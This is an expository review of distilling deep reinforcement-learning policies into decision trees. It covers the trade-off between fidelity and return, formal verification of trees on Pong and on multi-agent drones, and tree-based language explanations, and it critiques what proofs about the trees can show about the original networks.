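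A chosen set of states can also be too narrow. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* fitted its students for Ms. Pac-Man to 36 reconstructed states, one for each pair of the game's nine actions. Each state was meant to lie on the border between its two actions, so the sample shows little about what the network does most of the time. In the later version, Qian and colleagues used all the states from 1,000 episodes instead.

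Equal returns are weak evidence that two policies behave alike. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree matched its network's return while controlling the pole far more abruptly. Bewley warns against comparing two policies' actions at the same time step in separate runs. By step 200, the runs may have reached different states, so different actions don't necessarily mean the policies disagree.

A stricter test compares the distributions of state–action pairs that the two policies produce. If the distributions are identical, the policies act identically in every state they visit. A small student usually can't match the original's distribution exactly, and Bewley points out that getting closer need not improve either fidelity or return.

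### Is there a sensible compromise?

Zhou and Bewley both reject a compromise between the two goals, and Bewley writes that there is "no coherent halfway point". This advice suits a student that is already as good as its size allows, because any further gain in one measure must then reduce the other. But many students are well short of that point. Li and colleagues report that their advantage-based method both earned more reward than behavioural cloning and produced policies more consistent with the network. Zhou also claims only that high fidelity and high accuracy may be incompatible "in certain situations".

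Some users need a copy that both performs well and behaves like the original network. Suppose a company has run a network for years without an accident and wants to replace it with a tree. The tree has to perform well, but the company also has reason to want the same behaviour, because every change in behaviour makes the network's safety record less relevant to the tree.

Return can also help to test a description. If a tree agrees with the network in 99% of states but earns only a tenth of its return, the remaining 1% probably includes decisions on which the network's success depends. A tree that earns far more than the network has failed to copy the network's faults. Bewley says that researchers should not evaluate a student trained for fidelity by its return. This seems too strict, but it is a mistake to treat a high return as proof of a good description. Dahlin and colleagues avoid that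 mistake by reporting four measures separately: fidelity, return, the difference between the two policies' value functions, and the number of parameters.

### How the remedies affect the description

When a remedy for the objective mismatch gives up agreement with the network to gain return, the student becomes weaker evidence about the network. In the earlier example of a leaf that covers two states, a cloned tree agrees with the network in one state, but a tree trained on the advantage goes straight and agrees in neither. A reader of the second tree would wrongly conclude that the network goes straight in those states.

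VIPER's weights have a milder effect, because the student still copies the network's own actions. They make the tree more accurate in critical states at the expense of routine ones, so it may describe the network's important decisions better. Tuning the copy on reward or editing it by hand doesn't make it a better description of the network. After INTERPRETER's developers added their rule to the Seaquest program, the program rescued divers but the network still didn't. A tree trained on reward from the start isn't a copy of any network, so it doesn't describe one.

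Tree regularisation and the penalty of Messikommer and colleagues instead change the teacher network to make it easier to copy. This can improve the student's return and its agreement with the teacher at the same time. But the student is then a copy of the changed network, so it is useful as an explanation only if that network is the one in use.

### What the toy Pong proof covers

Bastani and colleagues used a simplified Pong with a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The player moves a paddle along the bottom, the other three sides are walls, and the game ends if the ball gets past the paddle. The network reached the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games, and the 31-node tree also played perfectly.

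The ball can start from infinitely many positions and speeds, so nobody can test them all. Bastani and colleagues instead set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. If it does, the same argument applies to the next round, and the player never loses. The ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so the trip down and back takes at most $2\times20/1=40$ steps.

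A tree makes this provable because it takes the same action throughout each leaf. The ball and paddle therefore move linearly within each region of states, and 40 steps of play can be written as one long formula of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, an automated solver, to search this formula for a starting state from which the ball does not return. The tree can lose if Z3 finds such a state, and is safe if Z3 proves that none exists.

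This is how Z3 found the losing start near the edge of the screen, described in the first section. Bastani and colleagues traced it to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action. They found that they could fix it either by adding a comparison to the tree or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9.

With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no losing starting state remained. The formula it checked contains the tree's thresholds and the game's equations of motion, but nothing from the network. The proof for the second repair also holds only for the longer paddle.

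The network did not share the tree's fault, but Bastani and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot tell whether the network loses from other starting states. The proof about the tree can't be used to determine this.

On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, which means that the pole settles at the upright position instead of merely staying up. The network and its tree both earned the full reward, but neither was stable. They therefore trained a new tree to copy a classical controller calculated from the equations of motion. Using an approximation of those equations, they proved that the new tree was stable near the upright position, but this proof doesn't apply to the original network.

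Bastani and colleagues say their goal is to learn policies they can verify. They replace the network with the tree, so a proof about the tree doesn't need to cover the network. Bewley instead describes their work as an attempt to prove properties of the network, and doubts that the proofs are valid for it. That objection does apply to anyone who treats a proof about the tree as a proof about the network.

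Verifying the network directly was much slower than verifying the tree with the tools of 2018. Bastani and colleagues checked how far the inputs in Atari Pong could change before the action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network with the same seven inputs, the verification program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

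### Can a verified tree vouch for a network?

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* makes the stronger claim that safety properties verified on trees also hold for the original networks. Its networks control drones that exchange coded messages while looking for three targets on a 20×20 grid, with 200 steps per episode. Most of the results are for teams of five drones.

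The researchers fitted one decision tree per drone to 100,000 examples. These trees, with about 1,800 comparisons each, matched their networks in 97.9% of test states. Trees that read only the raw observations matched them in 78.2%, so the result depended heavily on 50 variables that the researchers designed. It also depended on the type of message, because the match rate was only 86.3% and 84.7% for two kinds of network that exchange continuous signals instead of codes, although those networks completed the task almost as often as the ones that use codes.

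The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a random process. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability estimated from test data, 0.94 on average, and otherwise picks another action at random. It also replaces neighbouring drones with a statistical summary of how drones moved in 1,000 other episodes. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers calculated the collision probability for each pair of drones and added these up.

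The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. It failed the requirements for capturing all three targets in time and for dividing roles among the drones. The researchers then ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and reported six of the 18 properties:

| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
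| Safe separation throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks did slightly better than the model on every property, so the model's errors were on the cautious side. But all six differences exceed the reported 95% margins of error, although the study describes the safety differences as within them. The table also omits two of the five safety properties, deadlock and staying connected.

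The evidence in this table about the networks comes from running them, which doesn't require a tree. A proof would be most valuable for events too rare to show up in simulation. If the networks collided once in a million episodes, 10,000 episodes would almost certainly contain no collision, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model's estimate was right.

The study also derives a bound that needs no simulation. As in the bound for behavioural cloning, the two can part only after a first disagreement. If they disagree with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, then

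$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon$$

where each $p$ is a probability of failure. With $\varepsilon=0.021$ and $H=200$, the last term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound says nothing, as the study acknowledges.

To keep the guaranteed collision probability below 1% when the tree's is 0.3%, $H\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.007. That requires a fidelity of 99.9965%, or 99.9993% per drone if any of the five can cause the first disagreement. A test set of 20,000 states could not establish this, because even with no disagreements in the test, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 0.015%, roughly twenty times the per-drone limit.

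The researchers attribute the good match on safety to the fact that only 7% of the disagreements occurred in states where another drone was within two cells. This percentage resembles Bewley's fidelity on chosen states, but it doesn't account for how common such states are. Disagreements near another drone make up $0.021\times0.07$, or about 0.15%, of all states. If drones are that close in 10% of states, the trees match the networks in 98.5% of those states. If they are that close in only 1%, the trees match the networks in 85% of them.

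Even the result for the trees is less certain than it looks. The study estimates that each pair's collision probability could be off by 0.08 percentage points. Five drones form ten pairs, so the total could be 0.8 points higher, or 1.1%, which is over the limit. For seven drones, the study calculates a possible error of 1.68 points and says the total would still be well below 1%, which can't be right because the possible error alone is larger than that.

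### Explanations written from a tree

A tree can also be used to produce explanations in ordinary language. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of their method, in which a language model explains a decision from its path through a distilled tree. They tested it on a simulated rescue team, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims.

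The trees chose the same action as the agent in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and its strategy. Zhang and colleagues generate an explanation only when the two match, which avoids explaining an action the agent didn't take. But for the engineer with the least accurate tree, about one decision in six gets no explanation. These may be the unusual decisions that a user most wants to understand.

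The tree and the agent can take the same action for different reasons. The instructions to the language model describe the variables on the tree's path as the ones the agent chose to look at. The tree does use those variables, but nobody has established that the agent does.

The tree helped the language model recognise strategies. In some states, an agent that explores first and one that clears rubble immediately make the same next move. For agents that explored first, explanations based on the tree's path identified the strategy in 18 of 20 such cases. Explanations based on examples of the agent's states and actions identified it in none, because the model assumed that the agent would clear rubble at once.

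Predicting the next move correctly was poor evidence of understanding. For agents that followed a fixed route and ignored everything else, the model predicted 65% of moves from examples of states and actions but never gave the right reason. When given the tree's path, it predicted only 40% of moves but gave the right reason for 25%.

In a 2025 follow-up that includes the same results, Zhang and colleagues explain that the agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers could compare each explanation with the agent's real intention. The results show that the method can recover a programmed strategy. A trained network has no written strategy to check against, so its explanations are harder to verify. The trees were less accurate in the follow-up's two other environments, at 77.9% and 75.0%.

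In the follow-up, 29 people predicted the agent's next move more accurately with the explanations than without them. But they could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. Some even preferred explanations they knew did not fit the agent's strategy, because those explanations might have fitted a different agent.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanations are not guaranteed to reflect how the agent decides. They argue that an explanation only has to be accurate enough to be useful, like the rough ideas people have about why a pet behaves as it does. That standard is reasonable for someone who works beside a robot and needs to anticipate its next move, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for a hidden fault, because the explanation may be wrong exactly where the fault lies.

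### Testing whether the reasons match

Researchers can test whether the original network relies on the same inputs as the student by changing one input and checking whether the network's action changes. In Pong, where the opponent's height almost always matches the ball's, they could move the opponent and keep the ball where it is. A network that uses only the ball's position would not change its action.

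Statistics from ordinary games can't replace this test. Qian and colleagues calculate Shapley values, which divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs. In the definition they use, an input gets credit if its value helps predict the network's action in the states that normally occur. Suppose the two heights are always equal and the network uses only the ball's. Either height is then enough to predict the action, so each gets half the credit, including the one the network doesn't use.
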